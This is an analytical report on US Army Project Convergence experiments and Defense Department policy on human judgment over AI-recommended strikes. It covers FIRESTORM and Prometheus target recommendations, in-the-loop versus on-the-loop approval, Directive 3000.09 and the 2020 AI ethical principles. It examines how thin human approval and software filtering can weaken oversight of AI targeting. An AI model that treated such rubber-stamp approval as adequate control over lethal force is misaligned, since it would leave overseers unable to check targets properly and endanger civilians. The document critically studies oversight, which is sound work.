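# Project Convergence and US policy on human judgment in the use of force

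## How people approved AI targeting recommendations at Project Convergence

Project Convergence is a series of US Army experiments that link sensors, artificial intelligence software and weapons in one targeting network. Army Futures Command, which the Army created in 2018 to run its modernization, held the first round in August and September 2020 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Five more rounds have followed, the latest in July 2026. In the first round, software found targets and recommended a weapon for each, and people approved the strikes. Since 2012, Defense Department policy has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, so it matters what those approvals consisted of. Most of the public evidence about them comes from what officers told reporters.

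The 2020 exercise was small by later standards. More than 800 soldiers and civilians took part over five weeks (Lacdan, 2020, *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise*), and the Army staged live demonstrations for its senior leaders on 21 and 23 September. Brig. Gen. Ross Coffman, who directed the Army's work on new combat vehicles, ran the exercise. The scenario was a land war in 2035 in which the Army had to find and destroy the air defenses and long-range guns keeping it out, then send ground forces through the gap.

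The software that drew the most attention was FIRESTORM (FIRES Synchronization to Optimize Responses in Multi-Domain Operations), a prototype that had been in development in New Jersey for a couple of years. It recommends a weapon based on the terrain, the weapons available, their distance from the target and the number of other threats. It also keeps two units from firing at the same target, which operators otherwise check by telephone. C4ISRNET, a trade publication on military technology, reported from Yuma that operators could accept a recommendation with a few clicks.

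### In, on and out of the loop

Officials used the stock phrase "human in the loop" to describe the human role. The loop is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and carrying out the attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person has chosen or approved the target. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

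A simple way to tell the first two apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. In the loop, there is no shot. On the loop, the shot goes ahead. The screens and the software may be identical in both cases, which is one reason why people mix the terms up, as Army officials later did. (Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, sorts weapons into semi-autonomous and autonomous ones instead.)

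### From satellite to howitzer

Stars and Stripes, the US military's newspaper, described one 21 September demonstration step by step. Sensors on a satellite in low orbit picked up an object on the range. FIRESTORM classed the object as an enemy air defense weapon, ranked it as a target that had to be destroyed, and recommended a self-propelled howitzer. The first person involved was a commander, who decided to strike, and the soldiers at the gun then fired. The sequence took less than a minute.

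C4ISRNET describes the systems involved in a similar engagement, from the 23 September demonstrations, in more detail. The satellite images went to a ground station in Washington State, where a second AI system, Prometheus, combined them with other data and identified the target. The target then appeared on the operators' digital map. FIRESTORM recommended a long-range cannon, the operators approved, and the cannon fired at the target, 40 kilometers away. The time between identifying the target and ordering the cannon to fire was shorter than the shell's flight time.

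| Step | 21 September, Stars and Stripes | 23 September, C4ISRNET |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an object | Satellite sensors | Satellite sensors |
| Class it as a target | Software (FIRESTORM) | Software (Prometheus) |
| Rank it | Software (FIRESTORM) | Not described |
| Recommend a weapon | Software (FIRESTORM) | Software (FIRESTORM) |
| Decide to strike | A person (commander) | People (operators) |
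| Fire | People (gun crew) | Not described |

The two accounts disagree on which program did the classifying. This matters because a person who approves a target relies on the classification, and an Army official told C4ISRNET that Prometheus's accuracy was still improving. In some engagements, operators got their own evidence by sending a drone to look at what Prometheus had found before they went further. Nobody reported how often they did this.

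Officials also quoted different speeds, partly because they timed different parts of the process. The most prominent figure was a cut from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. C4ISRNET defined this as the time from the collection of sensor data to the order to fire, and it depended on the quality of the network. A year later, Gen. Mike Murray, who commanded Army Futures Command, and a staff officer put FIRESTORM at under 30 seconds, compared with 10 to 20 minutes for a traditional call for artillery fire (Murray and Hagner, *Project Convergence*, 2021). FIRESTORM's program manager, Ketula Patel, spoke to the magazine of AFCEA, a professional association for military communications. The resulting article, *Soldiers and Commanders to Assess FIRESTORM AI Technology*, gives a figure of 32 seconds for relaying data back to the people who will use it. If C4ISRNET's definition is right, the 20 seconds included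 the approval, so the person approving had only part of that time.

### One approval or two

During the Yuma experiments, in an interview for Breaking Defense's *A Slew To A Kill*, the reporter suggested to Coffman that it might be technically possible to have the AI fire the weapons too. Coffman answered that this was "nowhere on the scope" and that the Army was committed to having a human in the loop. On 23 September, after the second demonstration, Murray made a broader promise to the press, reported by Stars and Stripes: "There will always be, when you have a lethal decision, a human involved." Taken alone, "involved" could also mean a supervisor on the loop, but Murray went on to talk of keeping the human in the loop.

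Visiting journalists asked Coffman how the Army was applying the AI ethical principles that the Defense Department had adopted that February. He again pointed to the human's role. C4ISRNET quoted him as saying that the technology to remove the human existed, but that the Army would not use it for life-or-death decisions. He said the AI had identified and located the targets, and added, "A human then said, Yes, we want to shoot at that target."

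In the Stars and Stripes account, the commander gave one approval at the end, when the target, priority and weapon had already been chosen. AFCEA's *Artificial Intelligence Helps Define Army's Future* reports that officials at a media roundtable on 23 September described two approvals. A person approved the target, software then selected a weapon, and a person confirmed its release. The order matters as much as the number of approvals, because in AFCEA's account somebody had to agree that the thing was a target before the software matched a weapon to it.

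The best evidence for a separate first check comes from Doug Matty, the civilian director of the Army's AI task force, who spoke to reporters the month after the exercise. According to Federal News Network's report of his remarks, the operator touched an icon on the shared map, looked at the thumbnail image it brought up, and either classified the object as a threat or left it as an unknown to keep watching. The operator therefore had at least a position, a small picture and the software's suggestion to go on. Matty presented the brevity of this check as a gain, saying the exercise had reduced the operator's "touch time" by involving the operator only where the process required a human.

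Probably both descriptions are true of different engagements, or the one-approval version is a shortened account of the other. The Army did not publish the procedure, so outsiders can't tell which. The difference matters in practice because an operator who clicks once on a combined recommendation may have thought hard about whether the target is an enemy air defense weapon but not about whether the howitzer is the right gun for it, or the reverse.

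Besides making recommendations, FIRESTORM could aim some of the guns at Yuma. Some of the trucks there carried remote weapon stations, which are motorized roof-mounted guns that a soldier inside aims with a joystick and a screen. FIRESTORM's signals could swing such a gun onto the target, a function called "slew to cue". Coffman told Breaking Defense that the system did nothing beyond that. The gunner looked through the sights, decided whether to fire and pulled the trigger. For artillery, whose crews never see what they hit, a person had to confirm that the detected forces were an enemy or a threat before the fire mission began.

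FIRESTORM's role with these guns seems to conflict with what Patel told AFCEA before the 2021 round, that it would not get involved in direct fire, where a crew shoots at something it can see. Patel was talking about tank commanders, who would go on engaging targets as they saw fit while the software found other units to help. The Army may have narrowed the role after 2020, or Patel may have meant only that the software would not take over the crew's decision. The gunner at Yuma had an advantage over the operator with the thumbnail because the gunner could see the target live through the weapon's sights. But that view started out centered on the target the software had chosen.

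### What the Army left out

The Army did not report the error rate of the software that classified targets, how many recommendations the operators rejected, or how long they had to decide. Without those numbers, it is impossible to know whether requiring approval ever changed an outcome.

C4ISRNET's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* described ten Army operators at monitors below a bank of large screens. FIRESTORM's pop-ups often appeared almost instantly, and the operators rapidly reviewed and approved them. The targets were mock-ups on a test range and generals were watching, so the operators had little reason to reject a recommendation. They also may not have been typical users, since Patel said that soldiers would first use the system in 2021.

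FIRESTORM was supposed to pick the best weapon, not merely an available one. When asked about that benefit, Patel, the program manager, said the team did not yet have quantified data. Simulations planned for fiscal year 2022 were to supply it. The program had worked with a single "decision node" in 2020, and the developers wanted many more in 2021 so that they could check whether FIRESTORM's recommendations were right.

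Officials conceded that the AI systems were "brittle", C4ISRNET reported. The Army had trained them on more than 3.5 million images of tanks and other vehicles. AFCEA reported more narrowly that officials called the AI's recognition of "air defense artillery" targets brittle, which would be striking because the Army's showcase target was an air defense weapon. But AFCEA may have misread an abbreviation. It put "air defense artillery" in brackets inside a remark by Coffman that C4ISRNET printed as "aided target recognition", the general term for software that picks out targets for a person.

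Reporters saw a different kind of failure on the day. Roque's *Lessons learned* reported "multiple misfires" on 23 September, and C4ISRNET described two misses. In one, a Gray Eagle drone identified a threat and ordered a second drone to drop a glide munition, which the first was meant to guide, but the network connection dropped and the munition missed. In the other, a shell from the prototype long-range cannon landed close to its target and did not explode. The dropped connection shows that the network was unreliable, which also matters for remote approval because the network carries the picture that the approver looks at. Neither miss shows whether the software had picked the right target or the operator had checked it properly.

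### The language after 2020

Two weeks after the demonstrations, Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Project Convergence* (2020) listed the Army's draft aims for the next round, including "conditional autonomy in target detection, recognition, and prioritization". The paper does not define conditional autonomy, which usually means that a system works by itself under set conditions and hands control back to a person when those conditions are not met. The aim did not cover the decision to fire, but it covered the step at which Matty's operator had looked at a thumbnail and judged whether the object was a threat. The phrase no longer appeared among the 2021 objectives in Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Project Convergence* (2022), and there is no public explanation of what became of the aim.

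Matty defended keeping a person in the loop on grounds of efficiency, saying in May 2021 that it was "not a huge time sink" (Breaking Defense, *Project Convergence*, 2021). Matty said it had even sped up the mission, because the software spared the operator a flood of false detections and unneeded video. Under the plan for 2021, the machines would first compare data with one another, then select the contacts that were certain or surprising enough to show to a person. Matty acknowledged that the machines would track far more than people ever saw, but replied that radars and fighter jets already filter their data in this way. That answer is fair up to a point, but such filtering means that operators can veto only what the software puts forward, and much of the contrary evidence may have been filtered out.

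The 2021 round took place in October and November and involved all the services and about 110 technologies. Breaking Defense reported that the number of links between a sensor and a weapon rose from six to 27, and that FIRESTORM still recommended weapons to human operators. Robotic vehicles were assigned an area to scout and determined autonomously how to search it and report threats to the command post. Reporters saw no live demonstrations on the media day, so there is no independent account of an approval to compare with those from 2020.

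Murray and Hagner's article came out that same October. It said it was "Army policy" that a person always makes the decision, but the sentence's only footnote cites Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, a book about autonomous weapons, rather than an Army regulation. Murray and Hagner wrote that the debate over whether people should be in or on the loop was important, but that "we first need to prove that we can develop the loop."

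After the 2021 round, two people central to the exercise blurred the distinction between a person in the loop, who must approve a strike before it happens, and a person on the loop, who can stop a strike that would otherwise go ahead. Col. Toby Magsig, who had planned and run the exercise, said at an event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that there "still has to be a human on the loop". The transcript, CSIS's *Project Convergence*, shows that he then said Defense Department policy required a human decision-maker for lethal force, which describes a person in the loop. Gary Lambert, the lead analyst, said that people would have to be "on the loop or in the loop", as if either would do. This looks more like loose wording than a change of plan.

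Magsig and Lambert also gave details missing from the 2020 briefings. Lambert said, again without giving a number, that soldiers had rewritten algorithms in the field after false classifications of targets. Magsig warned that an algorithm could use up the Army's ammunition on targets that were already destroyed, and the team had proposed a standard message for reporting that a target had been destroyed. A commander who carefully checked each recommendation might catch that error, but only with up-to-date information. On some days, routine position reports took up 96 percent of the network's capacity, and Magsig wanted to reserve capacity for the images on which commanders base a decision to use lethal weapons.

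By then officials had given different reasons for keeping a person in the loop. Coffman had appealed to the Army's ethics, Matty to the department's AI principles, Murray to Army policy and Magsig to department policy. Stew Magnuson, a reporter who covered the 2021 round, understood the arrangement to be provisional. In *Army's Project Convergence Continues on 10-Year Learning Curve*, he wrote that a person pulls the trigger "at this point in the concept's development" because department policy calls for a human in the loop.

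From 2022, officials said little about approval. Lt. Gen. James Richardson, the deputy commander of Army Futures Command, previewed that year's round in *Project Convergence* (2022), a long article on data standards and cooperation with allies. He said FIRESTORM was ready to move toward development and described its job as "automation of the target-weapons pairing process", but did not mention a person approving the result.

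The fourth round, Capstone 4, ran from 23 February to 20 March 2024 in California. *Creating a 'kill web'* (Dickstein, 2024) quotes Alex Miller, a technology adviser to the Army's chief of staff, as saying that work which had taken people minutes now took seconds "because the workflows were entirely automated". Miller was describing the path from a sensor to somebody who could act on a target. Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment* (2024) reported that soldiers could send data to allies and other services without routing it through a human. This concerns passing information along, not permission to fire. Maj. John Donaho, who led one of the experiment's teams, wanted to get rid of the "15 telephone operators along the way", but still spoke of a commander who decides and a person who presses the button. The commander was now to decide "at machine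 speed". Miller and Coffman declined to give timings, for fear of helping adversaries, so it is unknown how long the commander had to decide.

In the scenario for Capstone 5, held in March and April 2025, an enemy had captured Fort Irwin, the Army's desert training center in California. Generals briefed the press afterward on shared data, robots and the need for launchers that could both attack and defend. Defense One's *Army's latest networked-warfare experiment 'took back' Fort Irwin* (2025) doesn't quote any of them on who approved a strike.

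Capstone 6 took place at Fort Irwin in July 2026, with about 10,000 participants and a new command network that uses AI to speed up commanders' decisions. Lt. Gen. Michael McCurry, who directed it, promised "more, better, and faster decisions than the enemy". *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* (Borgeson, 2026), the official account, does not describe how people approve targets.

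Anduril and Teledyne, which supplied the drones, were more forthcoming. Both explained how soldiers picked targets in terms of a human being "in" or "on" the loop, according to DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026). The military required a person in the loop for each AI-enabled decision by Anduril's Bolt-M, a small exploding drone. The difference between in and on the loop didn't matter to the soldiers who flew the drones. They looked at the video feed, identified what they saw and decided whether it was worth a strike. Sgt. Ramontez Bennett, who flew the Bolt-M, wanted better optics for this.

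That involves fuller human judgment than clicking on a thumbnail, but it belongs to a different system. The soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed either said their drones were not connected to the new command network or did not know whether they were, so their experience is little evidence of how a commander treats a recommendation sent over it. Anduril said it was looking for ways to "streamline and accelerate" targeting in future versions of the Bolt-M.

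## What Directive 3000.09 means by appropriate levels of human judgment

Magsig and Magnuson both cited Defense Department policy as the reason for keeping a person in the loop. That policy, Directive 3000.09, does not contain the phrase "human in the loop". Its latest published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the armed services to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

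This rule applies to the weapon's design, which must allow for human judgment. Separate clauses cover the people who use it. Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The services must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment. The glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "judgment".

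### Why judgment does not mean approving each target

The US government called "appropriate" "a flexible term" in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. It explained that no single level of judgment suits every context. The right level could vary with the weapon and the type of warfare, and even between functions of the same weapon. Tan (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the US mission to the UN had already explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate.

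In the 2018 paper, the government said the main aim was to ensure that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. A commander can form an intention before any particular target appears. For example, the crew of a ship under missile attack might decide to shoot down whatever flies at the ship in the next few minutes, and switch on an automatic defense to do so. They would have judged the threat, the place and the time without approving each shot.

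According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), human judgment requires broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) states more explicitly that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, but that the weapon can then operate by itself, so the requirement does not amount to having a human in the loop.

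The Congressional Research Service doesn't speak for the department, but the structure of the directive supports its reading. The judgment clause covers autonomous weapons, which by definition select targets without further human intervention. If judgment meant approving each target, no autonomous weapon could comply, and the department would have no reason to run a process for approving such weapons.

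The government took a similar position while the first Project Convergence was under way. In a commentary dated 1 September 2020 for the Geneva talks, the United States (2020) listed several kinds of autonomous function, including selecting and engaging specific targets that the commander or operator did not know of when activating the weapon. Three weeks later, Murray promised reporters at Yuma that a human would always be involved in a lethal decision.

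### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. It defines "target selection" as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets or groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system does the same, but is designed so that an operator can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

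The Congressional Research Service matches these categories to a human in the loop (semi-autonomous), on the loop (operator-supervised) and out of the loop (autonomous). This is a useful guide, but it makes supervised weapons look like a separate category, when under the directive they are a kind of autonomous weapon. Most of the extra scrutiny depends on whether a weapon is classified as autonomous.

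A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, choose when to fire and guide the munition, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select the target. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft therefore counts as semi-autonomous, even though nobody steers it after launch.

The operator may also select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank is too general to count. Tan gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, the definition does not settle whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected.

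### The senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The third approver is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

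At the first stage, the reviewers check that the design would let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment when using the weapon as the military plans, and that it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. At the second stage, they check that the controls, training and doctrine have been shown to make such judgment possible. Both stages include a legal review. If the officials refuse approval, the service may not go ahead.

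Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, from sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target objects rather than people
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with the same limit on targets
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

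The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".

It is hard to tell how often the department has used the review. In 2019 a department spokesperson said that no weapon had needed to go through it. As Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out, either no program had met the criteria or the department had waived the review for any that did. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Outsiders therefore had no example of the reviewers deciding what level of human judgment was appropriate for a real weapon.

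### What changed in 2023

The department's directives expire or need renewal after ten years, and the first version of Directive 3000.09 dated from November 2012. Before the rewrite, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* reported that the department saw no need for a broad revision. Some changes were administrative, since one of the under secretary posts named in the old text no longer existed. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible, told reporters on the day of release that the new version was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

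In *NOTEWORTHY*, Paul Scharre (2023), who had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, went through the new one clause by clause. He stressed that the judgment clause had not changed, and thought a change would have been very significant because the US had built its position at the UN around that clause. The table lists the main differences between the two directives.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
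|---|---|---|
| Judgment clause | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Same |
| Who may intervene | "Human operator" | "Operator", defined as a person |
| Specific target group | Not defined | Defined |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as intended | To give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| Modified weapons | No clear rule | New review after substantial changes |
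| Defensive exemption | People and weapon in the same place | Also covers networked defense and uncrewed vehicles |
| Who can request a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four officials |
| AI ethical principles | Not yet in existence | Apply to AI in these weapons |

Dropping "human" before "operator" does not change the directive's meaning, since an operator is by definition a person. The definition of "specific target group" matters more. Scharre called it the most significant clarification in the directive because it helps settle how much a weapon can do by itself and still count as semi-autonomous.

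The update also created a working group to advise the services on whether a weapon needs review and to support the officials who conduct it. Until then, the services had no clear place to ask. Officials in charge of acquisition must now make sure that programs document any claim to an exemption. These changes make it harder for a weapon to miss the review by accident, but the wider exemptions and easier waiver process mean that more weapons can skip it with permission.

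Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty requiring "meaningful human control" over such weapons, objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level of judgment is or who decides. The second objection is only partly right. The three officials decide for weapons that go to senior review, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, so nobody at that level has to decide for a system like the one at Yuma. The government's reply to the first objection is essentially its 2018 argument that a fixed level would not suit every case. That is reasonable, since missile defense allows much less time for thought than a planned artillery strike, but the argument would be more convincing if the department published how it had applied the standard to particular weapons. "Meaningful human control" would not remove the difficulty because, as Tan notes, it is just as ambiguous.

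Human Rights Watch also criticized the department for deleting references to "control". An unnamed official replied that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and that the directive still required human judgment. The deletion Human Rights Watch cites was in a passage about unauthorized parties taking control of a weapon. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still requires "operator control" over the selection of targets, so the deletion did not loosen the rule that matters most for Project Convergence.

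A third complaint concerned "unintended engagements", the accidents that the directive is meant to minimize. Human Rights Watch feared that the new definition covered only attacks on the wrong target, not other unintended harm. The official said that the aim had been to broaden the definition. The worry seems overstated, because the full definition also includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", which Human Rights Watch left out when quoting it.

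The 2012 version did not ban autonomous weapons, but both critics and officials misread it. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, recalls that Human Rights Watch had called it a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, while some leaders inside the department treated the review as a barrier to developing them. Horowitz said the new text did not prohibit any particular weapon system either.

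### Classifying the Project Convergence chain

The 2012 version of the directive was in force during the 2020 and 2021 rounds of Project Convergence. Its definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons were the same in substance as the current ones, so the 2023 glossary is a fair guide to how the Army's chain of sensors, software and guns would have been classified.

At Yuma, a person approved what the software had nominated. That approval counts as selecting the target, whether the operator gave one approval or two. The software did identify the object, but the directive defines "target selection" as identification "for engagement", and the object was only a potential target until the person approved it. A semi-autonomous weapon may identify potential targets and cue them to an operator.

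The glossary mentions software that prioritizes "selected targets", but in the account of the 21 September demonstration, FIRESTORM ranked the target before anyone had selected it. This probably doesn't change the category, because the glossary's list is not exhaustive. The wording does show that the drafters had a somewhat different sequence in mind, in which a person selects the targets and the software then ranks them.

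The definition sets no minimum decision time or amount of evidence, so an operator who clicks on a pop-up has selected the target just as much as a gunner who studies it through the sights. The directive also requires controls and displays that trained operators can readily understand, so that they can make "informed and appropriate decisions", but this requirement is separate from the classification.

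If the Army had let the gun fire automatically unless the operator canceled within a few seconds, the system would have been an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

| How the system works | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Software nominates a target, and the gun fires only if a person approves | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A person selects a particular tank formation, and software decides when to fire | Semi-autonomous | No |
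| Software picks a target, and the gun fires unless a person cancels | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes, except for some defensive uses |
| Software picks a target, and nobody can cancel | Autonomous | Yes |

The defensive exemptions would not have covered the Army's Yuma scenario, which was an attack on enemy air defenses. The veto-only version would have needed senior approval or a waiver before formal development and again before fielding. A few seconds in which to cancel allows little judgment, but officials could still have approved the system by also counting the commander's earlier decision to switch it on for a certain area and period.

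The system is harder to classify if soldiers still load the gun and fire it at whatever target the software picks. Firing it is a human intervention, so the system doesn't fit neatly under the definition of an autonomous weapon. But a semi-autonomous weapon requires an operator to select the target, and it is doubtful that one has if the soldiers can't see the target and only carry out the order. The directive has no category for software that directs a human crew.

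### Whether FIRESTORM is a weapon system at all

The directive may not cover targeting software. It does not apply to unarmed platforms or to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and it relies on the Defense Department's dictionary of military terms to define "weapon system". FIRESTORM carried no weapon, so the Army could have treated it as planning software outside the directive.

However, there is a good argument that FIRESTORM, the network and the guns together closely fit the glossary's description of a semi-autonomous weapon system. The glossary lists cuing targets to operators among the things such a system may do, which suggests that the software doing the cuing can be part of the system. FIRESTORM could also swing some of the guns onto a target.

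According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, people in practice still apply the category to the drone or munition that delivers the force. CSIS wants the department to extend it to software that selects targets and directs weapons, because that is where the decision to strike will increasingly be made. Tan also finds it unclear how the directive would classify AI systems that propose courses of action to commanders.

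The Yuma chain does not need senior review if it is semi-autonomous, because such systems are exempt, or if it is not a weapon system, because the directive would not cover it. But whether the software is part of a weapon system does affect which other requirements apply. If it is, it would need rigorous testing under realistic conditions and, under the 2023 text, data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. These requirements would not apply to a separate planning tool, even though the person approving a strike depends on its classification of the target.

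The rules were also looser for experiments. Under the 2023 definitions, "fielding" means operational use and excludes experiments, and formal development begins only after a program has matured its technology and passed a preliminary design review. An early prototype that selected and fired at its own targets might therefore not have needed senior approval for a trial at Yuma, although the general rules on design and testing for weapon systems would still have applied. The 2012 text defined neither term, so it is less clear whether such a trial needed approval in 2020.

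The Army's promise of a human in the loop therefore went further than the directive required. Coffman and Murray ruled out a kind of system that the directive would have allowed them to develop, subject to review. Magsig's appeal to department policy is correct only in the loose sense that a person has to decide to use the weapon. The promise was also convenient, since keeping a person in charge of selecting targets exempted the system from the senior review. In one respect the promise was weaker than the directive, because a person who approves a target with one uninformed click is in the loop but would hardly be exercising "appropriate" judgment.

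### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the update and requires the secretary to review the directive every year after that. The update is meant to ensure that the department adopts AI deliberately and keeps the systems within the chain of command.

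The memorandum doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force. It calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A person on the loop could do both. The memorandum also holds commanders accountable, but the obligations it lists in that passage concern free speech, privacy and unlawful surveillance rather than the choice of targets. Horowitz, by then out of government, wrote with Nguyen in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that an update had already been expected and made sense, but that everything depended on its contents, which were not yet known.

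No public text of the update could be found as of 5 December 2026, three months after the deadline. Meanwhile, the department aims to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the steps toward it without mentioning a revised directive, which is only weak evidence that none exists.

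The department could have finished the update without publishing it, but a law passed in 2023 requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. Later laws require annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notice to Congress of any waiver. None of these laws requires a person to approve each target, though a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defense bill in June 2026 would keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). Until the department publishes a new text, the 2023 version is the latest one outsiders can use to check the Army's practice.

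## The 2020 AI ethical principles applied to targeting recommendations

The AI ethical principles that the Defense Department adopted on 24 February 2020 apply to its AI in and out of combat. They cover software that only recommends a target, which Directive 3000.09 may not cover. Seven months after their adoption, journalists at Yuma asked Coffman how the Army was applying them.

### Origin and text

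The principles began with the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Defense Department then chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The defense secretary asked the board for recommendations in 2018 (Klare 2019, *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*). Over 15 months, the board held public listening sessions and expert roundtables, and tested its draft in a classified session and a tabletop exercise. It published its *AI Principles* on 31 October 2019.

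The board could only advise. The department kept its five headings but reworded the text under each of them. In substance, the adopted version in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* makes these commitments:

- Responsible: personnel will use appropriate levels of judgment and care, and will remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
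- Equitable: the department will take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in its AI.
- Traceable: the department will develop and deploy AI so that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, including through transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation.
- Reliable: AI will have explicit, well-defined uses, and the department will test and assure its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it exists.
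- Governable: the department will design AI to fulfill its intended functions, with some means of detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and of disengaging or deactivating a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

The directive applies to weapon systems, with or without AI. The board pointed out that the 2012 version didn't address AI as such. A missile defense that follows simple fixed rules falls under the directive but not the principles, while software that helps choose whom to promote falls under only the principles. FIRESTORM falls under the principles whether or not it counts as part of a weapon system. AP's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) gave as an example software that scans aerial imagery for targets, which is close to what Prometheus did at Yuma. The principles also cover development, so they applied to FIRESTORM while it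 was still a prototype.

However, the principles include no approval procedure like the directive's senior review. They name no official and set no consequences for a program that falls short. The board had also recommended a system for sorting military uses of AI by risk and a senior committee to keep AI projects consistent with the principles, but neither was part of the principles.

### Who answers for a wrong strike

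Suppose that the software at Yuma had misidentified a civilian truck as a missile launcher, an operator had approved the target, and a howitzer had destroyed it. Under the "responsible" principle, nobody could blame the software alone. A person would have to answer for the strike, but the principle doesn't establish which person.

In a supporting document to its *AI Principles*, the board described several layers of responsibility. The people who design, buy and test a system are responsible for that work, commanders and operators are responsible for their decisions in combat, and afterward the military must hold people to account for violations of the law of war. The board added that commanders and operators can be responsible only if they have suitable training and enough information about the situation and the system's behavior. It compared this requirement to consent, which must be voluntary,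 intentional and informed.

An operator who clicks on a FIRESTORM pop-up acts voluntarily and intentionally, but being informed depends partly on knowing how often the software is wrong. The Army may have told its operators the error rate, but it did not tell the public. Coffman told the journalists that a human had said yes to the target. His answer did not cover what that person knew, or who would be accountable for an error that began in the training images.

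The board wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as for their development, deployment and use. The department dropped "outcomes" and added "care". "Outcomes" most plainly covered a wrong strike, but the change probably makes little legal difference because commanders must follow the law of war anyway.

### Bias in target recognition

The board expected the "equitable" principle to matter more outside combat, because in combat the department already intends to harm its adversaries. It avoided the word "fair" for a similar reason, saying that the military wants its fights to be unfair.

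Unintended bias can affect targeting. If most of the training images show tanks in open desert, the software may make more mistakes in farmland full of trucks and tractors, endangering the people who live there. The size of the Army's training set is little evidence that it took "deliberate steps" against this kind of bias, because the total doesn't show how many images included civilian vehicles or what terrain they were in.

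### What the operator can see

The department's wording of the traceability principle was better for operators than the board's. The board had asked only that "technical experts" understand the system. The department changed this to "relevant personnel", which should include a person who approves strikes that the software recommends.

The principle is less clear about how much that person must understand. It calls for an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it operates, which an operator could get from a training course. It doesn't require the screen to show why the software nominated a particular object. An operator might know that FIRESTORM weighs terrain, distance and available weapons without knowing why it ranked one truck above another.

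The public evidence is mixed. The thumbnail Matty described helps users check what the object is but doesn't explain the software's ranking or choice of weapon. Lambert's remark that soldiers had rewritten algorithms after false classifications is better evidence, since someone must have understood the software well enough to change it. But those soldiers may not have been the ones approving strikes. The main public accounts of the exercise also don't say whether the Army kept records that would let an investigator reconstruct a recommendation.

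### Which uses the Army tested

Under the "reliable" principle, an AI system should have a defined use and be tested within it. The limits of FIRESTORM's use were unclear, although its general purpose was clear enough. For example, Coffman and Patel gave conflicting accounts of its role in direct fire, and testers would need to know which role was intended.

It would be unfair to fault the Army for trying an unproven tool at Project Convergence, which was a kind of test. But the test was narrow, and good results against mock-ups on a desert range would not have justified relying on FIRESTORM in a city.

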